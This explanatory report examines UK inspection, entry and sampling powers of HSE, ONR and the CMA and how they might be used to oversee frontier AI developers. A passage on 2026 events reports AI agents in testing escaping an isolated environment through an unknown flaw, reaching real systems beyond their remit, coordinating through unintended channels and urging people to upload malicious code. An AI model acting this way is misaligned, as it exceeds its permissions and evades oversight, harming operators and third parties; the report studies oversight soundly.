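# Inspection, entry and seizure powers of UK safety regulators, and their use on AI developers

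## What an inspection power is, and why Britain is debating one for AI

An inspection power is a legal power to go and look at premises, things, records or people, rather than rely on what a firm sends in. British officials hold such powers over factories, nuclear sites, restaurant kitchens and, where they suspect price-fixing, offices. Britain has no inspectorate for the development of advanced AI, although several existing powers apply to parts of an AI company's work.

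An AI developer may tell the government how much computation it used to build its latest model, what else it trained that year, and what its own staff use the model for. Officials can ask further questions, but no AI law obliges the company to answer them, and officials cannot enter its offices to check its statements against its logs.

In the first week of December 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to give Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, the full text of a report on its research. Anthropic had given internal data and documents to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, so that METR could judge how far AI was speeding up that research. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It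 also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. The version of the report that MPs could read had passages missing. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that these passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that their absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

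Byrne argued that a good reason for not publishing something isn't necessarily a reason for withholding it from people who will keep it confidential. Inspection regimes rest on the same idea. Inspectors routinely see trade secrets, and statutes commonly make it an offence to pass them on. But even a complete copy would give the committee only METR's account of Anthropic's records, not the records themselves.

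### How inspection differs from other checks

An information notice is a written legal demand to send documents or answers to a regulator. A firm that ignores one can face a fine or prosecution. But the firm's own staff do the searching and decide which folders a question covers, and the regulator may never learn of a file it did not know to ask for. An inspector on the premises might notice something that nobody mentioned.

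A voluntary test depends on the developer's consent throughout. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs tests of this kind. A developer gives it access to a model, often before release, and AISI's staff measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. This can produce strong evidence about the model tested, but much less about how the company built it or whether the company is already using a stronger one internally.

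In a hired audit, a company brings in outsiders on agreed terms. METR's review of Anthropic had this structure, whether or not Anthropic paid for it. British governments have encouraged such audits. UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), a ministerial statement, set the aim of a world-leading market in these services. An auditor whom the company trusts may get more access than a government inspector would, and METR did see material that Anthropic will not show to MPs. But the company decides whom to let in and can withhold the detail that others would need to check the auditor's work.

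### The parts of an inspection power

Kanishka Narayan (2026) recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833 in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as minister for AI on 12 October. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The new inspectorate began with four men for thousands of mills. The Act that created it is short enough to show how the parts of an inspection power fit together.

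An inspection power depends on an underlying duty, the legal obligation that the inspector checks is being met. The Factories Act 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and capped the hours of older ones. Without such rules, an inspector visiting a mill would have had no breaches to report.

The power belongs to an authorised officer, a particular person whom a minister or regulator has appointed. The officer can prove the appointment on arrival and is accountable for any misuse of the power.

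A trigger determines when that officer may act. The 1833 inspectors could enter whenever a mill was at work. This was a power of routine inspection, which requires no suspicion that anyone has broken a rule. Other powers allow only an investigation on suspicion, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Some also require a warrant, which is permission from a court or tribunal to enter and search named premises. The choice matters for AI because a regulator that needs grounds for suspicion will usually have to wait for a leak, an accident or a whistleblower, and a false statement about a training run may produce none of these.

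The statute also specifies which places inspectors may enter. In 1833 these were the mill and any school attached to it. Modern laws tend to cover business premises and give private homes more protection. A mill kept its machines, workers and books on one site, whereas an AI company may have engineers in London and its computers and records in another country.

An Act must also list what the officer may do, because under English law an official who enters without legal authority is a trespasser like anyone else. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), the King's messengers had broken into the house of a writer, John Entick, and taken his papers on a minister's order. The court found no law that permitted this, and Entick won damages. The list specifies whether an officer may only look, or may also take samples, copy files, remove equipment and require staff to answer questions. The Act usually makes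 obstruction an offence as well.

Safeguards limit how the officer can use these powers. A law may require the officer to give advance notice, provide a receipt for anything they take, or keep what they learn secret. It may also let the firm challenge the visit in court. Most such laws respect legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers from compelled disclosure.

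No British statute sets safety duties for training or containing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also identifies this gap. The other parts of an inspection regime depend on such duties, since without them an officer with a right of entry would have no safety duties to enforce.

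### Three regulators that already inspect

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) protects workers in Great Britain and members of the public whom their work might endanger. It is the successor to the 1833 inspectorate. Its main statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, obliges employers to keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". This general wording lets inspectors deal with new machines and chemicals in the workplace without a new Act for each. HSE is a useful comparison because its reach is broad, and its inspectors can visit ordinary firms that hold no licence and have done nothing suspicious.

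The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) protects people from nuclear accidents and guards nuclear material against theft and diversion. Operating a nuclear power station in Britain requires a site licence. ONR attaches conditions to the licence, and its inspectors check them throughout the life of the plant. Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few operators, requires inspectors with deep technical knowledge, and keeps dangerous secrets on site. ONR also checks whether an operator's declared stock of nuclear material matches what is there, which is similar to checking a declared amount of computation.

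The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) protects consumers and honest competitors from cartels and other abuses, but it is not a safety regulator. In a cartel case, it has to plan for the possibility that the people involved will hide or delete evidence. Most of that evidence is emails, messages and files, as it would be at an AI developer, so the CMA's handling of digital records and privileged documents is a better guide to inspecting a developer than a factory visit. But the CMA needs grounds for suspicion to use its cartel powers, so they are not a model for routine checks.

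### What there is to inspect at an AI developer

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function defined by its weights, the numbers it has learned. Anyone who copies the file of weights has copied the model. A training run is the computation that produces or updates those weights. The computer feeds in data, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The first run may take months. The developer then trains the same model further in shorter runs, for example to write code or to refuse dangerous requests. A company that declares "one training run" may therefore mean the first run or the whole sequence, and an inspector would need a legal definition to know which.

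During a training run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular points, partly so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. A dated series of checkpoints is physical evidence of how the training went.

Compute is the amount of computation used. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps such as an addition or a multiplication, or in chip-hours, one chip running for one hour. For a model that uses all its weights on every piece of text, a common rule of thumb is

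C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Take an invented model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need some 4.2 million hours for that, so 10,000 such chips would finish in a little over 17 days. Because the quantities constrain one another, a false figure for compute ought to clash with the number of chips, the dates or the electricity bill. An outsider who receives only the one figure cannot look for the clash.

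Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it built, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. Staff may use a new model to write code or run experiments well before its release. Rules that apply when a product reaches a customer do not cover this stage, where the trouble of 2026 began.

### From a promised bill to December 2026

AISI knows these systems better than any other part of the British state, but it has no inspection powers. It grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and employs more than 100 technical specialists. In a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) says that AISI had tested over 30 models by April 2026 and describes its role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions. It is not a regulator, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it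 has no legal power to make a company share a model.

The goodwill on which AISI relies failed twice in September 2026. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Later that month the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access resumed after 17 days. The episode showed that British testing could stop without anyone breaking a British rule, although a British statute might not have prevented the interruption, since both companies and the government making the request were American.

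The Labour government that took office in July 2024 told a Commons committee that AI needed its own law. It said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. No frontier AI bill followed. By his April 2026 answer, Narayan was defending a different approach, under which regulators deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use.

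That summer's incidents involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, and happened before the agents were put into use. In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

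Three days later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, gave Parliament the government's account. Agents had got round technical controls, in one case by exploiting a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated test environment, and had reached real systems their operators never meant them to touch. In one case hundreds of them had coordinated over several days through unintended channels, and some had tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code. The incidents all arose in testing or development environments, some with safeguards deliberately lowered, and one of the organisations concerned was AISI. Narayan said that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. If he was right, prevention depends largely on whether developers follow good practice when nobody is watching, which is the sort of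 thing inspectors check. He responded instead with £115 million for programmes on AI biosecurity and incident response, new security guidance, and a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill aimed mainly at essential services such as health and energy.

In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote of "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he was less keen on legislation at his party's conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human control, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted in the article thought this overstated the law, because a developer that trains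 on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners but does not face a ban. The lack of infrastructure is a more serious problem for supporters of inspection, because inspectors can only visit sites in the country.

The second statement, on 12 October, went further. Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that "we cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks. He confirmed that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and said ministers were considering how the cyber bill might deal with loss of control and the reporting of near misses. He accepted that managing the risks may increasingly depend on whether outsiders can independently check important claims about how AI systems are developed and operated. He promised to explore how British expertise in hardware could help, but proposed no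 officer, duty or right of entry.

On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, gave a more urgent warning about AI. AISI's directors had written to him in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their judgement, which they called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Burnham proposed four guardrails for an international agreement, including that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement left open whether the experts would have a legal right to make these checks or would need developers' permission. For now, Burnham asked companies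 to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models. A day later, Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) reported that the government was still refusing to commit to new AI laws.

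## Entering premises: routine inspection and entry on suspicion

HSE and ONR inspectors may enter a site to check whether the people running it are meeting their legal duties, even if they do not suspect a breach. The CMA's competition officers may enter premises only as part of an investigation, which the CMA cannot open without reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. Once it has those grounds, the CMA can ask a judge for permission to force entry and search the building. Health and safety law does not let HSE inspectors force entry or search a building, however strong their suspicion.

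The HSE and ONR rules suit cases where nobody has noticed a firm's errors, while the CMA's rules suit cases where a firm is hiding evidence. Anyone drafting a power over AI developers has to decide which kind of case to plan for.

### HSE: entry to check compliance

Section 20(2)(a) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* allows HSE inspectors to enter any premises they have "reason to believe it is necessary" to enter in order to carry health and safety law into effect. Wanting to check compliance is a sufficient reason. Inspectors must enter at a reasonable time, unless they think the situation is or may be dangerous, in which case they may enter at any time. Section 20 sets no notice period.

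Under section 20(2)(b), an inspector may bring a police constable only if they have reasonable cause to expect serious obstruction. Section 20(2)(c) lets the inspector bring anyone else the regulator has authorised, along with any equipment needed for the visit. HSE uses this power to take scientists and specialist inspectors into premises. It would also let a generalist inspector bring someone who can read training logs to an AI company.

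Inspectors also carry a document that HSE calls a warrant, although no judge has approved it. HSE prints it as a booklet, *Warranted powers of HSE inspectors* (HSE, 2022), which lists the laws under which the holder may act. It proves only that the holder has been appointed. The 1974 Act has no procedure for inspectors to obtain a warrant from a court.

The government reconsidered that gap when a 2012 Act made departments justify their powers of entry to Parliament. *A review of powers of entry* (2014), by the Department for Work and Pensions, recommended leaving HSE's powers unchanged. It argued that officials apply for warrants because they suspect an offence, whereas HSE may learn of a breach only by inspecting. HSE inspects many thousands of premises a year and prosecutes several hundred cases. The review also argued that where a breach is already obvious, someone may be in danger, and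 applying to a court would take time. It added that HSE also enters premises to prevent accidents and to understand past ones, while warrants belong to a system designed for prosecuting crimes.

The point about numbers would carry little weight for frontier AI, since visits to a handful of companies would not overwhelm the courts with applications. The point about knowledge is stronger, because if judges can approve entry only on suspicion, a regulator that has not yet inspected has no evidence to give them. But judges can be allowed to approve entry on other grounds, as ONR's rules for private homes show.

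HSE inspectors cannot use force. If an occupier turns an inspector away, the inspector has to stay outside, and the occupier commits the offence of intentionally obstructing an inspector. Inspectors also cannot search. HSE's staff guidance, *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers*, states that the 1974 Act "does not include a power of search and seizure".

An inspector may walk round the site, examine what is there and require a manager to produce a record. Going through drawers or computer folders in the hope of finding that record would be a search. Before searching, the inspector must tell someone entitled to consent that they may refuse, and then get their consent in writing. HSE advises its staff to take legal advice first. Section 20 can arguably be read more widely, because it also grants "any other power which is necessary" for enforcing the law. HSE relies on those words to copy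 a computer's contents in exceptional cases, but not to search a building. An AI inspectorate with the same powers would therefore need to know which log to ask for.

Inspectors can also enter homes without a court's permission. The Department for Work and Pensions gave the example of a fatal accident at a fairground, where the safety paperwork may be in the operator's mobile home. Where appropriate, inspectors ask for consent before entering, particularly at a home.

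### ONR: entry for safety and for security

ONR's powers of entry are in Part 3 of Schedule 8 to the *Energy Act 2013*. An inspector holds them only "if authorised", meaning that the inspector's written instrument of appointment must grant them. Two ONR inspectors may therefore have different powers. The 1974 Act also limits HSE inspectors to the powers that their appointments specify.

An authorised ONR inspector may enter any premises at any reasonable time if they have reason to believe entry is necessary to enforce nuclear law. The limit on hours does not apply in dangerous situations, as with HSE inspectors, or when the inspector thinks delay might harm nuclear security. The 1974 Act has no equivalent to the security exception, but a drafter worried about the theft of model weights might want a similar one.

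Because this power covers "any premises", an inspector can use it outside licensed nuclear sites, for example to check on nuclear secrets that somebody is keeping elsewhere. Part 3 also uses the narrower-sounding phrase "relevant premises", but only for what an inspector may do after entering, such as taking samples. Part 3 does not define the phrase, but it probably means premises that the inspector has power to enter, since those are the premises covered by the matching powers in the 1974 Act.

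The 2013 Act protects homes better than the 1974 Act. Unless the situation may be dangerous, an ONR inspector needs a warrant to enter one from a justice of the peace, who is usually a lay magistrate. The justice must think a warrant reasonable in the circumstances and must also accept either that there are reasonable grounds to believe someone is breaking nuclear law on the premises, or that the occupier has refused consent or seems likely to refuse it.

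Inspectors can obtain a warrant on the ground that consent was refused, without suspecting a breach. This contradicts the 2014 review's assumption that a warrant has to start from a suspected offence. Parliament can require a judge's permission without requiring a suspected breach, or the reverse. A law on AI could therefore allow routine inspections but require inspectors to get a magistrate's warrant when a company refuses entry.

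Part 3 gives no express right to use force or to search. Intentional obstruction is a criminal offence, and anyone who defies an inspector's lawful requirement risks up to two years in prison.

### CMA: no entry without a suspected infringement

Under section 25 of the *Competition Act 1998*, the CMA may investigate if it has reasonable grounds for suspecting a current or past agreement that restricts competition, or the abuse of a dominant position in a market. Without such grounds, it cannot use any of its powers under the Act in a cartel case, including those to send an information notice or to send an officer to premises.

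Once an investigation is open, section 27 allows an officer with the CMA's written authority to enter business premises without a warrant. The officer must normally give the occupier at least two working days' written notice, explaining what the investigation concerns and the possible consequences of not complying. No notice is necessary if the CMA reasonably suspects that the premises belong, or once belonged, to a business under investigation, or if the officer has taken all reasonable steps to give notice and failed. Notice therefore goes mostly to businesses that are not under investigation, such as a customer with relevant emails. Officers using section 27 may require people to produce documents, but they may not force their way in or search.

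For force and search the CMA needs a warrant under section 28, from the High Court (in Scotland, the Court of Session) or from the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. The judges must be satisfied that one of these grounds exists:

- There are reasonable grounds for suspecting that the premises hold documents that the CMA has already demanded and not received.
- There are reasonable grounds for suspecting that the premises hold documents that the CMA could demand, and that somebody would conceal, remove, tamper with or destroy them if it did.
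- An officer has tried to enter under section 27 and failed, and there are reasonable grounds for suspecting that the premises hold documents that the officer could have demanded there.

The second ground allows surprise raids because it does not require the CMA to ask for the documents first. The warrant lasts one month and names an officer, who may use reasonably necessary force. Since January 2025, under an amendment in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, each ground has also covered documents "accessible from" the premises. Before that, section 28 required a suspicion that the documents were on the premises, which worked poorly for companies that keep everything on remote servers.

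Section 27 does not apply to homes. Section 28A allows a warrant for a home if someone also uses it for a business's affairs or keeps business documents there. Only the first two grounds for a warrant are available, because the third requires that an officer tried to enter without a warrant and failed, and officers have no right to enter a home without one.

| Power | What must exist before entry | Permission from a court | Notice in the statute | Force | Search |
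|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, section 20 | Reason to believe entry is necessary to enforce the law | None | None | No | No |
| ONR, Schedule 8 | The same, plus authority in the inspector's appointment | Only for homes, unless there may be danger | None | No express right | No express right |
| CMA, section 27 | An investigation on reasonable suspicion | None, but homes are off limits | Two working days, except for suspects | No | No |
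| CMA, section 28 | An investigation and one of three grounds | Always | None | Yes | Yes |
| CMA, section 28A (homes) | An investigation and one of two grounds | Always | None | Yes | Yes |

Parliament kept the suspicion rule when it gave the CMA new powers over digital markets in 2024. Under section 74 of the 2024 Act, an officer may enter business premises only for a "breach investigation" and if the CMA has reasonable grounds to suspect that relevant information is on the premises or accessible from them. This is the most recent British model for entering a technology company's offices, and it does not allow routine inspection.

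### The home warrant that the Tribunal refused

In October 2023 the CMA suspected a secret cartel and asked the Competition Appeal Tribunal for four warrants. Three were for the business premises of two companies, in England and Scotland. The fourth was for the Scottish home of a man whom the courts call Mr X. The Tribunal heard the application in private on the evening of 12 October, with nobody there to oppose it. It granted the three business warrants and refused the one for the home.

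The disagreement was about the risk that documents would be destroyed. The Tribunal accepted that there were reasonable grounds to suspect relevant documents were at every address. For the companies' premises, it was also ready to infer that someone would hide or destroy them, even without evidence that anyone had started, because people in a secret cartel have a strong motive to do so. For Mr X's home, however, it required something to suggest that he had a propensity to destroy documents, particularly as other people lived there too.

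The CMA challenged this ruling in the High Court in *R (Competition and Markets Authority) v Competition Appeal Tribunal* (2024). By then it no longer wanted to search the house, but the Tribunal had labelled its ruling a guideline for future cases. The CMA pointed out that sections 28 and 28A describe the risk of destruction in identical words. It accepted that a home deserves closer scrutiny, but objected that evidence that a particular person is likely to destroy documents hardly ever exists at the start of an investigation, when it needs the warrant. Judges had granted home warrants in nine cases since 2017, and the CMA said the new test would make them practically impossible to get.

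Neither the Tribunal nor the companies took part, so the Attorney General appointed a barrister, Naina Patel, to help the court with the contrary arguments. She made some good points. Parliament had added section 28A later than section 28, when the government wanted stronger safeguards for homes. Any number of people might destroy a document in an office, but at home the risk depends on the occupier, who may only be a witness. The CMA fines companies, not their staff, so an individual has less to gain from a cover-up. A person who destroys papers at home also has nobody else to blame, which is a deterrent.

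Sir Julian Flaux, with whom Mr Justice Butcher agreed, found for the CMA on 22 April 2024. He held that the inference from a secret cartel may be enough for a warrant to search a home as well, depending on the person's position in the company and how deeply he or she was involved. Cartels are just as secretive when their members work from home. The Tribunal had wrongly treated a factor as a rule. The High Court's *Sealed order* (2024) declares only that the Tribunal was wrong to hold that "something more" is "always required", so a court can still refuse a warrant for the home of, for example, a junior employee who once sat in on a meeting.

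The judges also limited what the CMA has to tell the people it searches. The Tribunal had ordered the CMA to work out which of its supporting material it could disclose, although neither company had challenged its warrant. The High Court ruled that the Tribunal had no power to order this on its own initiative. A company can apply for more information or ask for the warrant to be set aside, and the CMA then has to justify anything it withholds. Until someone applies, the CMA only has to provide the warrant and an explanatory note.

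Searches of homes are likely to become more common. In the CMA's statement on the ruling, its chief executive said remote working had made it essential to be able to search them. HSF Kramer's *CAT wrongly refused warrant for CMA to raid domestic premises* (2024), a law firm's note, reports that the European Commission had carried out its first raid on an employee's home in 2022. AI researchers work from home too, but an AI regulator could not simply rely on the reasoning in Mr X's case, which depends on the secrecy of cartels.

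### Human-rights limits and the code of practice

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with these only where the law allows it and the interference is necessary for a recognised purpose, such as preventing crime. It must also be proportionate, meaning no greater than the purpose justifies. In Mr X's case, Patel argued that a court must weigh the interference against its purpose before granting a warrant to enter a home, even when the CMA has met the statutory conditions.

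These limits also protect companies. HSE warns its inspectors that using their powers may interfere with the rights of a corporate body, and tells them that any use must be "necessary, justified and proportionate" and that they should record their reasons. If an inspector gets this wrong, a court may exclude the evidence or the firm may sue for damages.

The Home Office's *Code of Practice Powers of Entry* (2014), in force since April 2015, sets out routine steps for applying these principles. Officials must have regard to the code. A breach is not unlawful in itself, but a court may take into account an official's failure to have regard to it. The code supplements statutes that are silent or give weaker safeguards, but it cannot remove a right of entry that Parliament has granted. It does not apply where another statutory code governs the entry.

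Under the code, officials should first consider whether a less intrusive method would work. They should normally give at least 48 hours' notice and try to get consent. They should visit at hours that are reasonable for the business, which may include the night if the firm takes deliveries then. They may use force only where the statute expressly permits it.

A firm given 48 hours' notice of an inspection can tidy up before the inspectors arrive. The Home Office therefore allows unannounced visits, where the official has the statutory power to make them, if a warning would defeat the purpose. It accepts that inspectors may need to arrive unannounced to see an institution's ordinary working day rather than a "pre-prepared impression". An inspector of an AI developer could make the same case for a visit to see what staff use an unreleased model for. It would be harder to justify an unannounced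 visit to read last year's training logs, unless there were reason to fear that someone might alter them.

The code also covers routine visits that become searches for evidence because the inspector finds signs of an offence. The inspector may then have to follow the stricter code that governs police searches.

Britain has around 900 powers of entry, according to the government's guidance, *Powers of entry*. Ministers reviewed 1,237 powers in 2013 and 2014 and agreed to reduce the total to 912. A department that wants a new one has to justify it through a Home Office process and get agreement across government before Parliament considers it. A new power to inspect AI developers would have to go through the same process.

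### An implausible figure and no suspect

Suppose Parliament required AI developers to report accurate figures for their training runs, and a company reported a model the size of the invented one described earlier. By the rule of thumb, training that model should take about 4.2 million chip-hours. But the company also reported using 2,000 chips for 17 days, which is 816,000 chip-hours, about a fifth of that.

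The figures could have several innocent explanations. The company may have left out rented chips or counted only the last stage of training. The model may use only some of its weights on each piece of text, in which case the rule of thumb gives too high an answer. The official reading the form finds the figures odd but does not think anyone has broken the law.

With HSE's power, the official can enter the company's premises. The law allows entry to check whether the company has met its reporting duty, and the odd figures give her good reason to think a visit is necessary. She can arrive on a weekday morning with an engineer and ask for the records that show which chips ran which jobs. She could have made the same visit even if the figures had matched. ONR's power gives the same result, provided that her appointment authorises entry. To act proportionately, she would probably have to telephone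 first, since a short explanation might settle the matter.

She cannot use the CMA's power to enter. The High Court heard in Mr X's case that "reasonable grounds for suspecting" has a subjective and an objective side, so the regulator must hold the suspicion and the facts must justify it. Nobody holds a suspicion here, so there can be no investigation, and therefore no entry under section 27 and no warrant. She cannot send an information notice either. She can ask the company to explain, but it can decline.

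A fivefold gap might itself be reasonable grounds for suspicion, since suspicion requires much less than proof. If the regulator took that view, it could enter the company's offices under section 27 without notice. A warrant would be harder to get. On the second ground, judges would want some reason to expect destruction, and a discrepancy in a form that the company itself submitted is weak evidence of a cover-up.

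But this reply helps only where the figures conflict. A company that set out to deceive would make sure its figures agreed. Its form would look better than the honest company's, and officials would have no grounds to suspect it. A regulator is unlikely to catch such a company unless it visits companies with consistent figures, and the suspicion rule forbids those visits.

The objection to routine entry is that officials may look through a company's secrets out of curiosity alone. HSE's rule limits this to some extent, because an inspector has to connect each visit to a legal duty and cannot search. Those limits also make the power weak against a company that resists. If staff lock the inspector out, she can have them prosecuted months later, but she cannot stop them deleting the records that afternoon. The CMA could enter without warning if it had a warrant.

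### Laws that contain both rules

Parliament can provide for both routine inspection and entry on suspicion in the same field. *Powers of Entry Review* (Department of Energy and Climate Change, 2014) describes how the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 does this. Under section 25, a minister can authorise international inspectors to enter any site subject to inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. Under section 29, a justice of the peace can issue a warrant to enter and search premises if there are reasonable grounds for suspecting an offence.

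Nuclear law has a similar division. ONR can inspect without suspecting anyone, while the Atomic Energy Act 1946 lets ministers send people into places where they have reasonable grounds to believe unauthorised atomic work is going on. In AI, the equivalent would be routine visits to declared developers and a separate power to enter an undeclared data centre.

Consumer law gives officers milder powers of entry. According to Business Companion's *Investigatory powers of consumer law enforcers* (2015), enforcers such as trading standards officers give a business two working days' written notice of a routine inspection. They need a court warrant to enter a private home, or any premises where they may have to force their way in. Under these rules, the official with the odd figures could write to the company on Monday and read its records on Thursday.

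## Taking samples and running tests

An HSE inspector who has entered a building may examine and measure the things inside it, take samples, and order people not to disturb anything she needs to examine. She may also test things or take them away, but only if they appear dangerous. Paragraphs (d) to (i) of section 20(2) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* set out these powers, and ONR inspectors have nearly the same ones. In its digital markets work, the CMA can also order a company to run a test on its own systems, which neither safety regulator clearly has the power to do.

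Parliament wrote the safety powers with machinery and chemicals in mind, so their wording would fit an AI developer's chips much better than its model weights. Unlike a chemical, a model may also behave differently during a test.

### From looking to taking away

Suppose a press in a metal workshop has crushed a worker's hand, and the air smells of solvent. Under paragraph (d), the inspector may examine and investigate as far as is necessary to enforce the law.

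Paragraph (e) lets her direct that the premises, or "anything therein", stay undisturbed for as long as the examination reasonably requires. The direction can be general or limited to "particular respects", so she could let the workshop reopen but forbid anyone to adjust the press. If inspectors aren't certain the firm will comply with an informal request, HSE tells them to put the direction in writing and set a fixed period, which they can extend. It suggests using the power where a machine's setup may be essential evidence, or where the inspector has to come back with an expert or testing equipment. It also warns inspectors not to rely on a report the employer is commissioning on the equipment, because the employer may be able to withhold it as privileged.

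Paragraph (f) allows the inspector to take the measurements, photographs and recordings she considers necessary. Paragraph (g) allows her to take samples of any article or substance she finds, and of the air in or near the building. Neither power requires any sign of danger, so she can sample a drum of solvent even if nobody has complained about it.

Paragraph (h) allows the inspector to have an article or substance dismantled or tested, but only if it appears to her to have caused danger to health or safety, or to be likely to. The press qualifies. She must not damage or destroy it unless enforcement makes that necessary. Before the test, she must consult whoever she thinks appropriate about its dangers. If someone with responsibilities at the premises is there and asks to watch, she must let them, unless their presence would prejudice the safety of the State. Under HSE's guidance, inspectors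 should also contact the firm before any test that will irreversibly alter the item, and keep enough of it for an independent test or, if they can't, film or otherwise record what they did.

Paragraph (i) lets her take the press away, again only if it appears dangerous. She may keep it for as long as necessary to examine it, prevent tampering before she finishes, or have it available as evidence. She must leave a notice identifying the press and the power she used. Before taking a substance, she must, where practicable, give a responsible person a marked portion of a sample so that the firm can run its own tests.

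### The nuclear version

Paragraphs 11 to 14 of Schedule 8 to the *Energy Act 2013* give ONR inspectors the same powers, if their appointments authorise them. ONR inspectors may also test or take a thing because this is desirable for nuclear security, even if the thing endangers nobody. A similar ground would cover a badly guarded server.

| Power | HSE: section 20(2) | ONR: Schedule 8 | Must the thing appear dangerous? |
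|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | (d) | Paragraph 13 | No |
| Order it left undisturbed | (e) | Paragraph 14 | No |
| Measure, photograph, record | (f) | Paragraph 13 | No |
| Take samples | (g) | Paragraph 13 | No |
| Dismantle or test | (h) | Paragraph 11 | Yes, but ONR may also act for nuclear security |
| Take and keep | (i) | Paragraph 12 | Yes, but ONR may also act for nuclear security |

Paragraph 14 of the *Energy Act 2013* lets an ONR inspector freeze "relevant premises" and the articles or substances in them. Paragraph 24 defines these as premises that the inspector has already entered, by consent or under her power of entry. HSE's version covers premises that the inspector "has power to enter". On that wording, an HSE inspector could send the order before her visit, whereas an ONR inspector has to enter first. This difference could matter a great deal where a firm can delete its evidence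 in seconds.

ONR inspectors also have a power over computers that section 20 does not spell out. If a document they need is in electronic form, paragraph 16 lets them require access to any computer used in connection with it and "inspect and check the operation" of that computer, even if there is no sign of danger. This is the closest either safety regime comes to an express power to test a developer's system, although it is evidently meant to establish whether a record is reliable.

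### Why a sample is good evidence

A firm that chooses its own sample can send the regulator a jar of its cleanest solvent. An inspector picks the drum herself, and if she picks at random she can also work out how much the result is worth. Suppose a fraction f of a firm's records is false, and she checks n records at random from a very large number. The chance that she misses every false one is

(1 − f)ⁿ

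If 1% of a firm's records are false, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 5% chance of finding no false ones, whether the firm holds a hundred thousand records or a hundred million. If only one in a million is false, she needs to check about three million records to get that chance down to 5%.

An inspector has to prove that the laboratory tested the sample she collected. HSE's guidance tells inspectors to use proper containers and seals, and requires a label with the premises, a description, the date, and the inspector's name and title. Inspectors divide the sample into three parts, giving one to the occupier, sending one for analysis and keeping the third. If the firm's chemist disagrees with HSE's, someone else can test the third part.

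Digital files suit this procedure because every copy is identical. An inspector can seal a file by computing its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If she and the firm both record the code, either can show years later that a copy matches the file she took. She cannot use the hash to tell whether the firm altered the file before she arrived.

### What an inspector could sample at an AI developer

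A checkpoint is the closest thing to a physical specimen. It shows how many weights the model has, and an outsider can run it to see what it does. A checkpoint of the invented model, with 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each, should fill about 200 gigabytes. But a checkpoint does not show how much data went into the model or what else the company trained. To check that one checkpoint led to the next, someone would have to repeat part of the training. A copy in a government office would also be a second target for thieves, so an inspector might do better to record the file's hash and order the company to preserve the file where it is.

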